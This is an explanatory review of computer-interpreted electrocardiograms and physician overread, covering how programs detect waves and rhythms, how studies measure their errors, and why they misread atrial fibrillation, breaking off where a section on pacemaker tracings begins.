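# Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms and Physician Overread

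## How a program reads an electrocardiogram and who checks it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds and in twelve leads, each showing the same heartbeats from a different direction. Since the 1960s, computer programs have written diagnoses on these recordings, and hospitals have expected physicians to check those diagnoses. The program's diagnostic text is called the machine statement. The physician's check, which ends in a signed report, is called the overread, and the person who does it, usually a cardiologist, is the overreader. Researchers have measured how often the programs are wrong and how many of the errors physicians remove.

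### What the tracing shows

A normal heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse from the sinus node, a patch of tissue in the atria (the heart's small upper chambers). The impulse spreads across the atria, pauses at the junction with the ventricles (the large lower chambers that pump the blood out), and then runs through the ventricles in about a tenth of a second. On the tracing, the atria produce a low rounded bump called the P wave, and the ventricles produce a tall narrow spike called the QRS complex. A nearly flat stretch called the ST segment follows. Then a broader hump, the T wave, appears as the ventricles recover electrically for the next beat.

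A clinician looks at the shape of these waves and at their order and timing. The shape reflects the condition of the heart muscle. A raised ST segment in a patient with chest pain can mean a blocked coronary artery, and a hospital may send the patient to have it reopened within the hour. Very tall QRS complexes suggest a thickened ventricle. The order and timing show the rhythm, meaning which part of the heart starts each beat and whether the impulse gets through. In normal rhythm, called sinus rhythm, a P wave precedes every QRS complex at a steady interval. In atrial fibrillation, the atria beat chaotically, the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals. Physicians often prescribe blood thinners for it to prevent stroke. If P waves and QRS complexes occur independently of each other, the electrical connection between the atria and ventricles has failed and the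 patient may need a pacemaker. In a patient with a pacemaker, the tracing shows a paced rhythm, in which the device triggers some or all beats. A misread rhythm can lead to a patient taking a blood thinner unnecessarily or going without one they need.

### From voltage to statement

Unlike the neural networks that came later, a conventional program follows steps that its engineers can write down in order. *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring* (Jenkins, 1983) reviews the first quarter century of such programs and describes the steps in detail.

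The first step is digitising the signal. The voltage at the skin is a few thousandths of a volt, so an amplifier enlarges it about a thousandfold, and a converter measures it at regular intervals and stores each reading as a number. The American Heart Association recommended at least 500 readings a second, with a precision of 10 microvolts. At that rate, a ten-second recording from twelve leads contains 60,000 numbers.

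The program next filters the signal to smooth out muscle tremor, mains hum and the slow drift of the baseline with breathing. A filter strong enough to remove tremor also flattens the sharp peaks of the QRS complex. To avoid this, a program that Bonner and Schwetman of IBM built in the late 1960s with Pordy at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York compared each important point before and after filtering. If the two values were within 0.025 millivolts of each other, the program kept the filtered one. If they differed by more, the point probably sat on a steep part of the QRS complex, and the program kept the original.

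A program finds heartbeats by measuring how steeply the signal changes. It divides the difference between neighbouring readings by the time between them to get the slope, (y₂ − y₁)/Δt, and marks a QRS complex wherever the slope passes a threshold. Abnormal beats that start in the ventricles often rise more gently than normal ones, and the IBM program missed them at its first threshold. Bonner and Schwetman lowered the threshold to catch them, but the program then counted peaked T waves as beats, so they added a rule that rejected any candidate too close to the wave before it.

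After locating the beats, the program sorts them by shape, picks out the dominant type, and measures where each wave begins and ends, how tall it is, and how long the intervals last. The IBM program stored 288 such measurements per tracing.

The program begins something like diagnosis only at this point. Programs have done this in two ways, and most apply rules. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (Macfarlane and Kennedy, 2021) gives the example of an R wave (the upward part of the QRS complex) taller than 1.5 millivolts in the lead called aVL, which is a sign of a thickened left ventricle. A program combines many such tests with "and", "or" and "not" to check whether the measurements meet the criteria for a statement. The rules are cardiologists' own criteria, so they are easy to inspect and dispute.

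Statistical programs use Bayes' theorem instead. For each possible diagnosis, the program multiplies how often patients with that condition have measurements like these by how common the condition is among the hospital's patients. It chooses the diagnosis with the largest product and prints a probability. Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist at the Veterans Administration hospital in Washington, introduced a program of this kind in 1975. He tested it on 1,192 patients whose diagnosis rested on evidence other than the ECG, such as catheterisation. Jenkins reports that it classified 86% of them correctly, against 68% for a reading of the standard twelve-lead tracing without a computer. However, 79% of the test patients had heart disease, and the program did best when its developers adjusted the assumed frequencies to the diagnostic problem, which an ordinary hospital cannot always do. The output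 could also confuse readers. Macfarlane and Kennedy point out that the probabilities had to add up to one, so when a later ECG showed a second abnormality, the probability of the first fell even though the patient still had it.

### Why rhythm needs its own analysis

A program can read the shape of a heartbeat from one good example, and averaging several beats together makes that example cleaner. Rhythm, however, depends on how each beat relates to the next, and above all on how the P waves relate to the QRS complexes. Averaging can destroy this information. In 1966, a group led by Stark tried to bring out the P waves by subtracting an averaged QRS complex from the signal. The method failed for irregular P waves, because P waves that are not synchronized with the QRS complexes cancel each other out in the average.

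Programs analyse rhythm separately, and any wave the detector missed is also missing from that analysis. The P wave is small and slow, so it looks like baseline drift, and in abnormal rhythms it often falls on top of a QRS complex or a T wave. Pipberger's first program searched backwards from each QRS complex for a P wave and, if it found none, treated the wave as absent. It found P waves consistently only in normal sinus rhythm, where they are in the expected place. When the Mayo Clinic compared its program with physicians on 6,162 tracings in the early 1970s, missed P waves outnumbered all other errors of detection and measurement combined.

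Programmers tried to work around the gap. The IBM program ran what its makers called a P-train test, which looked for a few regularly spaced P waves, measured their spacing, and checked the places where further P waves should be hidden. The program also analysed each lead separately and added up points, and it printed a common rhythm only if its total exceeded six. For one group of dangerous fast rhythms that are hard to tell apart, it printed all the candidates with the sentence "A cardiologist should be consulted."

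If a program fails to detect the P waves, it has little to use except the spacing and shape of the QRS complexes. Spacing alone cannot distinguish atrial fibrillation from a sinus rhythm with frequent extra beats, since both are irregular. The problem has persisted since the early machines. Macfarlane (2022), in *The Application of Computer Techniques to ECG Interpretation*, still named the P wave as one of the hardest parts of the ECG to measure accurately, and noted that developers had no database of arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms) for testing their software.

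### From the mainframe to the cart

Pipberger began in 1957 with a program that only found and measured waves. He tested it on 395 recordings and chose technically poor ones because he expected hospitals to produce many of them. The computer took about 15 seconds per record, and the measurements failed only in patients with arrhythmias. Cesar Caceres started a rival project in Washington in 1959. Pipberger used three special leads set at right angles, which reduced the amount of data. Caceres used the twelve leads that physicians already knew, processing them one at a time, and his first version needed 64 minutes of computer time per lead. The twelve-lead approach prevailed because it was familiar, and by Jenkins's account, programs that used it handled 95% of computer-assisted ECGs by the early 1980s.

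The US government released ECAN, a version of Caceres's program, in 1969, and universities and companies adapted it to their own computers. Commercial services followed, including Telemed, which received ECGs by telephone from hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices and sent back a report within five minutes, with a physician's overread as an option. Telemed came to process a large share of the country's computer-read ECGs, but it published almost nothing about how its program reached a diagnosis and treated its performance figures as proprietary.

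In Glasgow, Macfarlane's group installed a small computer inside the Royal Infirmary around 1971, with one technician to run the tape recorder and another to watch the signal. Microprocessors then allowed the program to run at the bedside. By the end of 1978, IBM was advertising a cart that printed the tracing and its interpretation within minutes, at a list price of $19,800. The German-language review *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*, however, names Marquette's 12SL, from 1980, as the first commercial program built into an ECG machine. In the mid-1980s, Marquette began selling a database that archived a hospital's ECGs.

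Estimates of how many electrocardiograms were processed by computer were made by different people using different methods, but they all rise steeply. Jenkins gives 200,000 in the United States in 1970 and more than 7 million in 1978. The estimate for 1976 was 4 million of roughly 80 million recorded. *Computerized Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1987) put the computer's share at about 15% of some 100 million by 1983. *A Brief History of Computer-Assisted Electrocardiography* (1990) put the world total above 100 million a year, and *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018) gave the same figure for the United States alone.

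### One tracing on its way to a signature

A technician sticks ten electrodes on the patient and presses a button. Within a minute or so the cart prints the twelve leads, the heart rate, the main intervals and the machine statement. The tracing is an unconfirmed ECG until an overreader signs it.

The first reader is the clinician who ordered the ECG or is treating the patient. In an emergency department, that clinician looks at the printout immediately, often between other tasks, and decides whether to call the catheterisation team, start a drug or send the patient home. The recording also goes to an archive, where it waits in a queue for the overreader, who opens it hours or sometimes days later, usually without having met the patient. In the routine Grauer and colleagues described in 1987, the overreader puts a check mark beside each of the program's correct statements, changes or deletes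 the wrong ones, scans the tracing a last time for anything the program missed, and then signs.

The delay in verification dates from the early systems. The Regional Medical Programs Service (1972), a US federal agency that supported several of them, reported that the computer could return an interpretation within minutes, while a verified one took twelve hours or less on average when the centre processed its tracings in batches. Twelve hours is quick for a report, but a patient having a heart attack needs treatment much sooner. Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989), in *Potential Benefits of a Computer ECG Interpretation System for Primary Care Physicians*, printed the tracing of a 53-year-old woman with an evolving infarction (a heart attack in progress) in the lower wall of the heart. All four of their physicians suspected it without seeing the machine statement, which listed normal sinus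 rhythm, a nonspecific T-wave abnormality and some possible causes of that abnormality, but no infarction. An overreader could have corrected such a statement the next morning, but whether the patient got the right treatment would have depended on the first reader.

The physician's signature is also useful when a program reads the patient's later ECGs. Some programs compare a new ECG with the previous one, and Hewlett-Packard's system of the 1970s compared it with the last one that a physician had confirmed. If an early comparison program at Latter-Day Saints Hospital in Salt Lake City had misread the first tracing, it reported changes in the second that had never happened.

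Hospitals have differed in who checks the program's reading, and in whether anyone does. The 1972 report allowed the overreader to be a cardiologist at the computer centre, a local cardiologist, or the physician who had ordered the ECG. In the last case, the first reader and the overreader are the same person. Guthrie and Singleton sent a questionnaire about overreading to 1,451 hospital-based physician executives in 1989 and titled their summary *No pattern seen in survey for overreader qualifications* (1990), but only 413 replied, so the evidence is weak. *Improving ECG Services at a Children's Hospital* reports that the number of officially read ECGs at one hospital rose from 53 a month to 216 after a digital system arrived, while admissions and outpatient visits stayed level. The more likely explanation is that many earlier tracings had never reached an official reader, though staff may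 instead have begun to record more ECGs once it was easy.

### What the program was for

The first argument for these programs was that they would spare physicians the work of reading ECGs. Gimbel, Dunning and Farrell (1971) reviewed the government-funded projects in *Computer Assisted EKG Analysis and the Regional Medical Programs*. They wrote that as long as a trained physician evaluated each interpretation, the program saved only the time spent measuring intervals, which technicians already did in some hospitals. They also cited a projected cost of $2.50 per ECG, against about $15 for a conventional one, but this saving depended on high volume and on the program becoming so reliable that physicians could stop supervising it.

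Physicians kept checking tracings after computers began interpreting them, but they spent less time on each one. The Regional Medical Programs Service expected a cardiologist's reading time to fall by half, partly because tracings the computer called normal needed "no more than casual verification." Fifteen years later, Grauer and colleagues cited an average of 97 seconds for a cardiologist to read an ECG unaided and a reduction of 50 to 75% with proper use of the computer's interpretation, which leaves about 24 to 49 seconds. Some of the time saved is harmless, since cardiologists don't need to measure the heart rate again by hand. The rest has to come from looking less closely at what the program has already described, so a faster overread may be a weaker check.

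Computer interpretation also came to serve readers with less training than a cardiologist. According to the 1972 report, cardiologists were clustered around large medical centres while rural hospitals went without, and a program could be used where a cardiologist would not go. Once the program was built into the cart, anyone who could press the button could get its statement. Grauer and colleagues, writing for family physicians, thought its greatest benefit to less experienced readers was a backup opinion that might point to findings they had not considered. A cardiologist can treat the statement as a draft and correct it, but a reader who knows less than the program is poorly placed to notice when it is wrong.

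It also exposes that reader to two well-known weaknesses of judgement, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Anchoring is the tendency to let a first suggestion, whether from a program or a colleague, influence a later judgement. Either can lead to the same wrong report. A physician with automation bias may see "atrial fibrillation" on the printout and never look for P waves, while an anchored physician may look, find small bumps before the QRS complexes, and dismiss them as noise because the printout has already suggested atrial fibrillation.

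Grauer and colleagues considered unquestioning acceptance of the program's statement the main danger of computer interpretation. They warned that a physician might admit a healthy patient because the statement suggests an infarction, or that an inexperienced physician might overlook a real infarction because the statement does not mention it. They recommended that less experienced readers write down their own impression before looking at the statement. They considered either order acceptable for experienced readers, but did not test whether experience protects against the program's influence.

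### How to count the errors

Studies of these programs rely on a few measures. The invented counts below illustrate these measures for 1,000 tracings, 100 of them from patients who have atrial fibrillation.

| | Atrial fibrillation present | Atrial fibrillation absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine statement: atrial fibrillation | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Machine statement: another rhythm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
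| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a program reads 1,000 tracings, 100 of them from patients with atrial fibrillation, and labels 135 as atrial fibrillation, 90 of them correctly, its accuracy can be measured in three ways. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program finds, which is 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of unaffected patients whom it correctly does not label, which is 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct, which is 90 of 135, or 67%. A physician holding a printout that reads "atrial fibrillation" needs this last figure, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has atrial fibrillation, the same program would find 90 of the 100 true cases among 10,000 tracings and wrongly label 495 of the other 9,900, so its positive predictive value would drop to 15%.

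The check needs its own measure, the correction rate, which is the share of wrong machine statements that a reader changes to the right one. In the table, the program makes 55 errors (45 false alarms and 10 misses) in 1,000 reports. An overreader who fixes 44 of them and introduces no new errors has a correction rate of 80% and signs 989 correct reports. An overreader who signs everything without looking has a correction rate of zero but still signs 945 correct reports, so the accuracy of their final reports differs by less than five percentage points.

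Agreement between physician and program is an even weaker guide. Grauer and colleagues noted in 1987 that agreement is higher when physicians say whether they accept a machine statement than when they read the tracing blind and a panel compares the results. Jenkins's review describes a 1966 project in which technicians measured the waves by hand and the program's output matched the overreading cardiologist's in all but 19 of 4,469 tracings. It also describes a one-year trial of ECAN in Denver, begun in 1969, in which cardiologist and computer agreed completely on 42% of tracings. The programs and the definitions of agreement differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the method of checking alone, but neither figure is very informative without knowing whether the physician saw the tracing or the program's output first.

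All these measures also depend on a reference reading, the expert or clinical judgement that a study treats as correct. In the literature that Grauer and colleagues cite, expert readers differed from one another in 30 to 40% of interpretations, and from their own earlier reading of the same tracing in 10 to 20%. The choice of reference can also favour one kind of program. Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography, a European project that ran from the 1970s into the early 1990s, tested programs on 1,220 patients against their documented clinical condition and, separately, against the consensus of eight cardiologists. Macfarlane and Kennedy report that the rule-based programs came closer to the cardiologists and the statistical ones closer to the clinical facts. For a thickened ventricle or an old infarction, researchers can at least look for evidence outside the ECG. Grauer and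 colleagues argued that no such evidence exists for most rhythms, so the reference has to be another person reading the same tracing.

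## Machine rhythm readings compared with expert readings

The best-known comparison of ECG programs left out rhythm, which avoided the problem of finding a reference for it. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on the same 1,220 tracings from the European project Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography. The sample contained 382 control patients and 838 with a thickened ventricle, an infarction or both. The median program classified 69.7% of the tracings correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3%. The programs fell furthest behind on thickening of the right ventricle, detecting 31.8% of cases while the cardiologists detected 46.6%. The best programs nearly matched the most accurate cardiologists.

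Even the cardiologists misclassified almost a quarter of the tracings. Willems and colleagues could detect this only because their reference diagnoses did not depend on the ECG. In a rhythm study, the experts' own reading is the reference, so every disagreement counts as the program's error. Such a study measures how much a program disagrees with cardiologists, but it cannot detect a tracing that both misread.

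### Rhythm in hospital patients

Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005), in *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm*, studied 4,297 consecutive recordings from a university hospital in New York. They tested GE Healthcare's 12SL program, which descended from Marquette's 1980 program. One of two experienced cardiologists overread each tracing. If that cardiologist disagreed with the program's rhythm statement, the second also read the tracing, and the two reached a consensus.

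Expert readers revised 13.2% of the program's rhythm statements. The program did far worse on paced tracings, and without them the revision rate fell to 7.8% (307 of 3,954). About half of those 307 revisions changed the main rhythm. In the other half, the program identified the underlying rhythm correctly but misdescribed the extra beats that interrupted it.

Poon and colleagues also broke the errors down by rhythm. The program failed to recognise only 1.3% of sinus rhythms, but it printed "sinus rhythm" on 9.9% of tracings with other rhythms. It missed 9.2% of atrial fibrillation cases and reported atrial fibrillation on 1.1% of tracings without it. Because that 1.1% is a share of all tracings without the condition, it does not show how often a report of atrial fibrillation was wrong. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation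 and atrial flutter*, quote the positive predictive value from the same study as 85%, so about 15 in every 100 reports of atrial fibrillation were wrong. These figures are consistent if about 6% of the tracings showed atrial fibrillation. Among 1,000 tracings, the program would then find 58 of 64 true cases and add about 10 false ones.

The study probably undercounted errors, because if the first cardiologist accepted a wrong statement, the second never saw the tracing and the statement counted as correct. According to NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), the hospital where the study took place, attending cardiologists had checked every computer-read ECG there for more than 25 years and changed the statements where necessary. The 7.8% is best understood as the rate at which experienced overreaders found something to change.

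Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, compared computer rhythm readings with those of two expert overreaders on 2,112 randomly selected tracings. The program identified the rhythm correctly on 88.0% of the tracings. It was correct on 95.0% of the 1,753 tracings in sinus rhythm and on 53.5% of the 359 in other rhythms. The non-sinus tracings made up 17% of the sample and accounted for 167 of the 254 errors.

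A program that printed "sinus rhythm" on every tracing would have scored 83.0% on this sample, only five points below the tested program's overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a rhythm program, since most of the score comes from patients whose rhythm is normal. Shah and Rubin also found that 54% of the tracings with a wrong rhythm contained other major errors, as would be expected if the program's other statements depend on the same detected waves.

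Shah and Rubin's totals also give a rough breakdown of how the program classified the 359 non-sinus tracings. It identified the rhythm correctly on 192, labeled about 45 as the wrong abnormal rhythm, and labeled the remaining 122 or so as sinus rhythm. About a third of the non-sinus tracings were therefore labeled sinus rhythm, compared with 9.9% in Poon and colleagues' study. This difference is too large to be due to chance. It probably arose because the two samples had different mixtures of abnormal rhythms, and programs do much better on atrial fibrillation than on rarer rhythms.

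Guglin and Thatai (2006) published a broader count of disagreements, including findings other than rhythm. The program misread 206 of their 2,072 ordinary hospital tracings, or 9.9%, according to *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025). Only 16 of the 206 errors involved infarction or ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle). Most of the rest involved arrhythmias, faults in the conduction of the impulse, or pacemakers.

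Small samples can make a program look better than it is. In *Diagnostic accuracy of automated computerised electrocardiogram interpretation*, Turley, Roberts and Evemy (2007) had a panel of cardiologists read one week's tracings from a hospital department without seeing the machine's interpretations. They found no false negatives in the machine's readings. But there were only 70 tracings, from patients referred by family doctors or awaiting surgery, and such a group may include hardly any difficult arrhythmias.

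### Seven programs on the same tracings

These studies tested one program each, on different patients, so they cannot show whether some programs are better than others. Manufacturers do not release their software for comparative tests on stored recordings. For *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia*, De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020) therefore converted digital ECGs back into voltages and played them into seven commercial machines as if a patient were attached. The recordings came from hospitals and acute-care centres in the United States, Italy and Australia, with some from a European ambulance service and a university hospital. After exclusions, including all patients with pacemakers, 2,123 recordings remained.

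All seven programs agreed on the rhythm in about five tracings out of six. A cardiologist read the other 346 without seeing any program's interpretation, and De Bie then confirmed each reading or discussed it with the cardiologist until they agreed. De Bie worked for Mortara, which made one of the seven programs, and the published results identify the programs only by letter. The final reference readings were sinus rhythm for 1,881 tracings, atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter (a related rhythm in which the atria beat very fast but regularly) for 183, and other abnormal rhythms for 59.

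| Rhythm | False alarms, best to worst program | Missed cases, best to worst program |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-sinus rhythm | 2.1% to 5.5% | 7.5% to 12.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.7% to 4.4% | 2.7% to 9.9% |
| Other abnormal rhythms | 1.5% to 3.0% | 30.5% to 55.9% |

False alarms are given as a percentage of tracings without the rhythm, and missed cases as a percentage of tracings with it. In the middle row, the program with the lowest false-alarm rate (0.7%) wrongly reported atrial fibrillation or flutter on about 14 tracings, while the one with the highest (4.4%) did so on about 85. Each program found between 165 and 178 of the 183 true cases, so more than nine in ten of the first program's reports of the rhythm were correct, compared with about two in three of the second's. A physician who has learned to trust this finding on one machine may therefore be wrong to trust it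 on another.

Each program missed between 18 and 33 of the 59 rarer arrhythmias (bottom row), which explains much of the difference between the results of Poon and colleagues and those of Shah and Rubin. Atrial fibrillation and flutter made up three-quarters of the abnormal rhythms here, which kept the overall miss rate near the 9.9% in Poon and colleagues' study. The same software would have a higher miss rate in a sample with a larger share of the rarer rhythms.

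De Bie and colleagues assumed that the programs were correct when they all agreed, and experts confirmed this on all 282 tracings they checked, half of them abnormal. This is good evidence for the abnormal readings, since the check covered nearly all the abnormal tracings on which the programs agreed. But it covered only 141 of the 1,645 tracings read as sinus rhythm, and a perfect score on 141 is still compatible with an error rate of about 2%. The programs could all have missed some 30 abnormal rhythms in the remainder, which is not negligible beside the 109 that the reviewers found among the disputed tracings. The method may also slightly overstate the programs' accuracy, because each machine recorded every tracing three times and the researchers kept the most representative or the least abnormal of the three statements, whereas a hospital usually acts on one.

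### Error rates from 2% to 39%

The lowest error rate in this literature comes from Japan. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, examined 50,000 consecutive overread tracings from medical check-ups and judged the machine's diagnosis inappropriate in 1,108, or 2.2%. The most common mistake was a false report of infarction, which made up 29.3% of these errors. Atrial fibrillation was involved in 54 errors, roughly one for every 900 people examined, and most of these were false alarms in people with slightly irregular sinus rhythm or extra beats.

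The highest error rate comes from Kraik and colleagues, who recorded ECGs from 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints on a single model of machine in Poland. Specially trained medical students read the tracings first. Two cardiologists then verified the students' readings independently, without seeing the machine's interpretation, and resolved differences by consensus. They judged the machine's interpretation to be wrong for 208 tracings (39.5%).

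In the same article, the researchers sorted 193 of the misread tracings by type of error, and the article gives no type for the other 15. The program missed an abnormality in 112 tracings and reported one that was absent in 111. These counts total 223, so 30 tracings contained both kinds of error. The percentages by type are shares of the 193, not of all patients, so a false-negative share of 58% means that the program missed something in about 21% of the people tested. For falsely reported arrhythmias, the abstract prints 28%, but the count of 41 tracings gives 21.2%.

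Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the machine's text with the signed report for 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the reports. Any difference in wording counted as a change, even if the diagnosis stayed the same, so this figure is not an error rate, though it is sometimes mistaken for one.

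| Study | Tracings | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katoh and colleagues | 50,000 from check-ups | Diagnosis judged inappropriate | 2.2% |
| Poon and colleagues | 3,954 from a hospital, none paced | Rhythm statement revised | 7.8% |
| Guglin and Thatai | 2,072 | Significant disagreement on any finding | 9.9% |
| Shah and Rubin | 2,112 selected at random | Wrong rhythm | 12.0% |
| Chiu and colleagues | 159,630 from a hospital | Any change to the text | 31.3% |
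| Kraik and colleagues | 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints | Any wrong or missing finding | 39.5% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the range in reported error rates comes from how studies define an error. Kraik and colleagues counted missed ischaemia, wrongly reported conduction faults and misjudged voltages. Their arrhythmia category has 41 false reports and 33 misses. If no tracing had both, 74 patients (14%) had an arrhythmia error, close to the 13.2% that Poon and colleagues found with paced tracings included. But Poon and colleagues changed the main rhythm on only 3.8% of non-paced tracings. In the Cedars-Sinai record, physicians deleted the words "sinus rhythm" from 1,245 reports and added them to 1,619, each about 1% of the total.

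How researchers set the reference also matters. The Polish cardiologists read each tracing blind. The check-up figure from Japan and the revision rates from the two American hospitals come from overreaders who could see the machine statement, so these figures may omit some errors that a blind reader would have counted.

The share of reports that physicians change also depends on the overreader. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. All of them reviewed reports from the same program, though its version changed over the period. The overall rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, but unevenly, with a peak of 47.6% in 2015–16. Chiu and colleagues suggest improved software as a possible reason for the fall. Physicians growing more willing to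 leave the text as it was would have the same effect, and counts of edits cannot separate the two explanations.

Experts disagree with each other even when they haven't seen a machine reading. De Bie and colleagues asked three experienced cardiologists which tracings needed a clinician's immediate attention for a possible heart attack. The most cautious flagged about twice as many as the least cautious, though both worked in the same department. Experts probably agree more about rhythm than about urgency, but Katoh and colleagues note that even experts can find P waves hard to recognise. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, a review of articles published up to 2002, found that physicians of every specialty and level of training often made errors when judged against expert readers, as did the software.

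Part of the difference in error rates between check-up programmes and hospitals comes from the mix of patients. Shah and Rubin's program correctly read 95.0% of sinus tracings and 53.5% of the others. At those rates, it would misread about 7% of tracings in a clinic where 5% of people have a non-sinus rhythm, and about 17% on a ward where 30% do.

The mix of patients has an even stronger effect on the positive predictive value. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and a share p of patients who have the condition, it is

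PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

Shah and Rubin report a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93% for non-sinus rhythm. These figures produce the following counts for 10,000 tracings in each setting.

| | 5% have a non-sinus rhythm | 30% have a non-sinus rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| True cases the program reports | 360 of 500 | 2,160 of 3,000 |
| False alarms | 665 of 9,500 | 490 of 7,000 |
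| Positive predictive value | 360 of 1,025, or 35% | 2,160 of 2,650, or 82% |
| "Sinus" statements that are wrong | 140 of 8,975, or 1.6% | 840 of 7,350, or 11% |

In the first setting, two out of three reports of an abnormal rhythm are false, so a physician there has good reason to doubt each one. Reports of sinus rhythm are almost always right. On the ward, reports of abnormal rhythm are mostly correct, but one in nine reports of sinus rhythm misses an arrhythmia. An overreader who moves from one setting to the other should change which reports to check most closely, though the printout doesn't indicate this.

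Shah and Rubin reported a positive predictive value of 59.3%, while the formula gives 68% for their sample. The program printed about 324 non-sinus statements, of which 192 (59.3%) named the right rhythm. The difference must arise because they accepted a statement as correct only if it named the particular arrhythmia. By that standard, "atrial flutter" printed on a tracing of atrial fibrillation is an error, although it alerts the physician to an abnormal rhythm. If any non-sinus label counts as a detection, the same totals imply a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 95%, and the two predictive values in the table become 41% and 85%.

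Katoh and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. Most errors about atrial fibrillation in the check-up population were false alarms, but among 272 consecutive misreadings from a cardiology outpatient clinic, the program had missed atrial fibrillation in 51. Few people at a check-up have the condition and many patients at a heart clinic do, so similar software tends to raise false alarms in the first setting and miss cases in the second.

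### Why programs misread atrial fibrillation

Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that describes in detail how programs detect atrial fibrillation on a standard resting ECG. They think programs probably look for irregular QRS complexes and missing P waves, as a cardiologist does, but also accept many irregular "P waves" in place of none. Either feature can appear without atrial fibrillation.

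Lindow and colleagues collected every ECG that the Glasgow program labelled "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter" at 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden in the first half of 2016, keeping one per adult patient. Experienced readers reviewed all 988 and rejected 62 of the 908 diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (7%). Some of the rejected diagnoses had already led to treatment.

In 33 of those 62 cases the patient was in sinus rhythm with premature atrial beats. Such a beat starts early, in the atria but outside the sinus node, and its P wave is often hidden in the preceding T wave. The early beat makes the QRS complexes irregular, and at least one appears to have no P wave. If the ordinary P waves are also small, the program has little evidence against atrial fibrillation. Lindow and colleagues reproduce one such tracing. It contains a short run of premature beats, and the small P waves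 before most of the QRS complexes are easiest to see in a single chest lead.

Other causes of irregularly spaced beats lead to the same error by the program. Six of the 62 patients had premature beats from the ventricles. Another six had a partial block between the atria and the ventricles, which stops some impulses and leaves gaps where beats are missing. Five had only sinus arrhythmia, a variation in the rate of an otherwise normal rhythm.

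Noise can add waves as well as hide them. Statements of atrial flutter were wrong in 27 of 80 cases, far more often than those of atrial fibrillation, and 12 of the 27 patients were in sinus rhythm. Flutter produces a continuous series of regular waves between the QRS complexes, and a patient's rhythmic movement can produce something similar. In one published example, the program misclassified the effect of left leg movement as flutter waves. The baseline was undisturbed in lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms. This pointed to leg movement as the source, because excluding the leg would not have removed true flutter waves from that lead.

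Programs also miss atrial fibrillation. The baseline in atrial fibrillation often has small, irregular waves, some of them large enough to be mistaken for P waves. Katoh and colleagues think this is why programs report a conduction delay, sinus arrhythmia or extra beats in patients who have atrial fibrillation. If the fibrillation waves are very small and the QRS complexes are fairly evenly spaced, the program may report normal sinus rhythm. Members of the Japanese task force had met several patients whose atrial fibrillation had gone untreated for years after such readings. A 71-year-old man at a community check-up had atrial fibrillation that the experts considered obvious, but the program reported a conduction delay with sinus arrhythmia, and he was told to come back in a year.

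Programs are more likely to miss atrial fibrillation and flutter, and to report them falsely, when the heart rate is fast. Across the seven programs that De Bie and colleagues tested, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 3.5% once the heart rate reached 100 beats a minute, and the average miss rate rose from 5.3% to 7.3%. This is probably because a fast heart rate leaves less room between the T wave and the next QRS complex in which to find a P wave.

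Engineers can fairly easily reduce either false alarms or missed cases of atrial fibrillation, but reducing one usually increases the other. A program that accepts very small bumps as P waves will raise fewer false alarms in patients with faint P waves, but it will also detect false P waves in more patients with atrial fibrillation. A stricter program does the reverse. De Bie and colleagues concluded that manufacturers had balanced these errors differently. The program with the fewest false alarms for atrial fibrillation was not the one with the fewest missed cases.

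## Errors on pacemaker rhythms

The comparison of seven programs excluded every patient with a pacemaker, and the 7.8% revision rate from New York applies only to tracings without one. Programs do much worse on tracings with a pacemaker.

### What a pacemaker adds to the tracing

A pacemaker is a battery-powered device that sits under the skin, usually below the collarbone, with one or more wires running through a vein into the heart. When the heart doesn't start a beat in time, the device sends an electrical pulse down a wire and the muscle around the tip contracts. The pulse usually lasts half a millisecond or less and appears on the tracing as a thin vertical line, which clinicians call a spike.

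The wave after the spike depends on where the wire ends. A pulse in the atrium produces a P wave, and a normal QRS complex follows if the connection to the ventricles works. A pulse in the ventricle produces a wide QRS complex, because the impulse spreads slowly through ordinary muscle instead of along the heart's fast conducting fibres. The wire usually ends in the right ventricle, so the impulse reaches the left ventricle late. The QRS complex therefore looks much like that of left bundle branch block, a fault in the fibres that supply the left ventricle.

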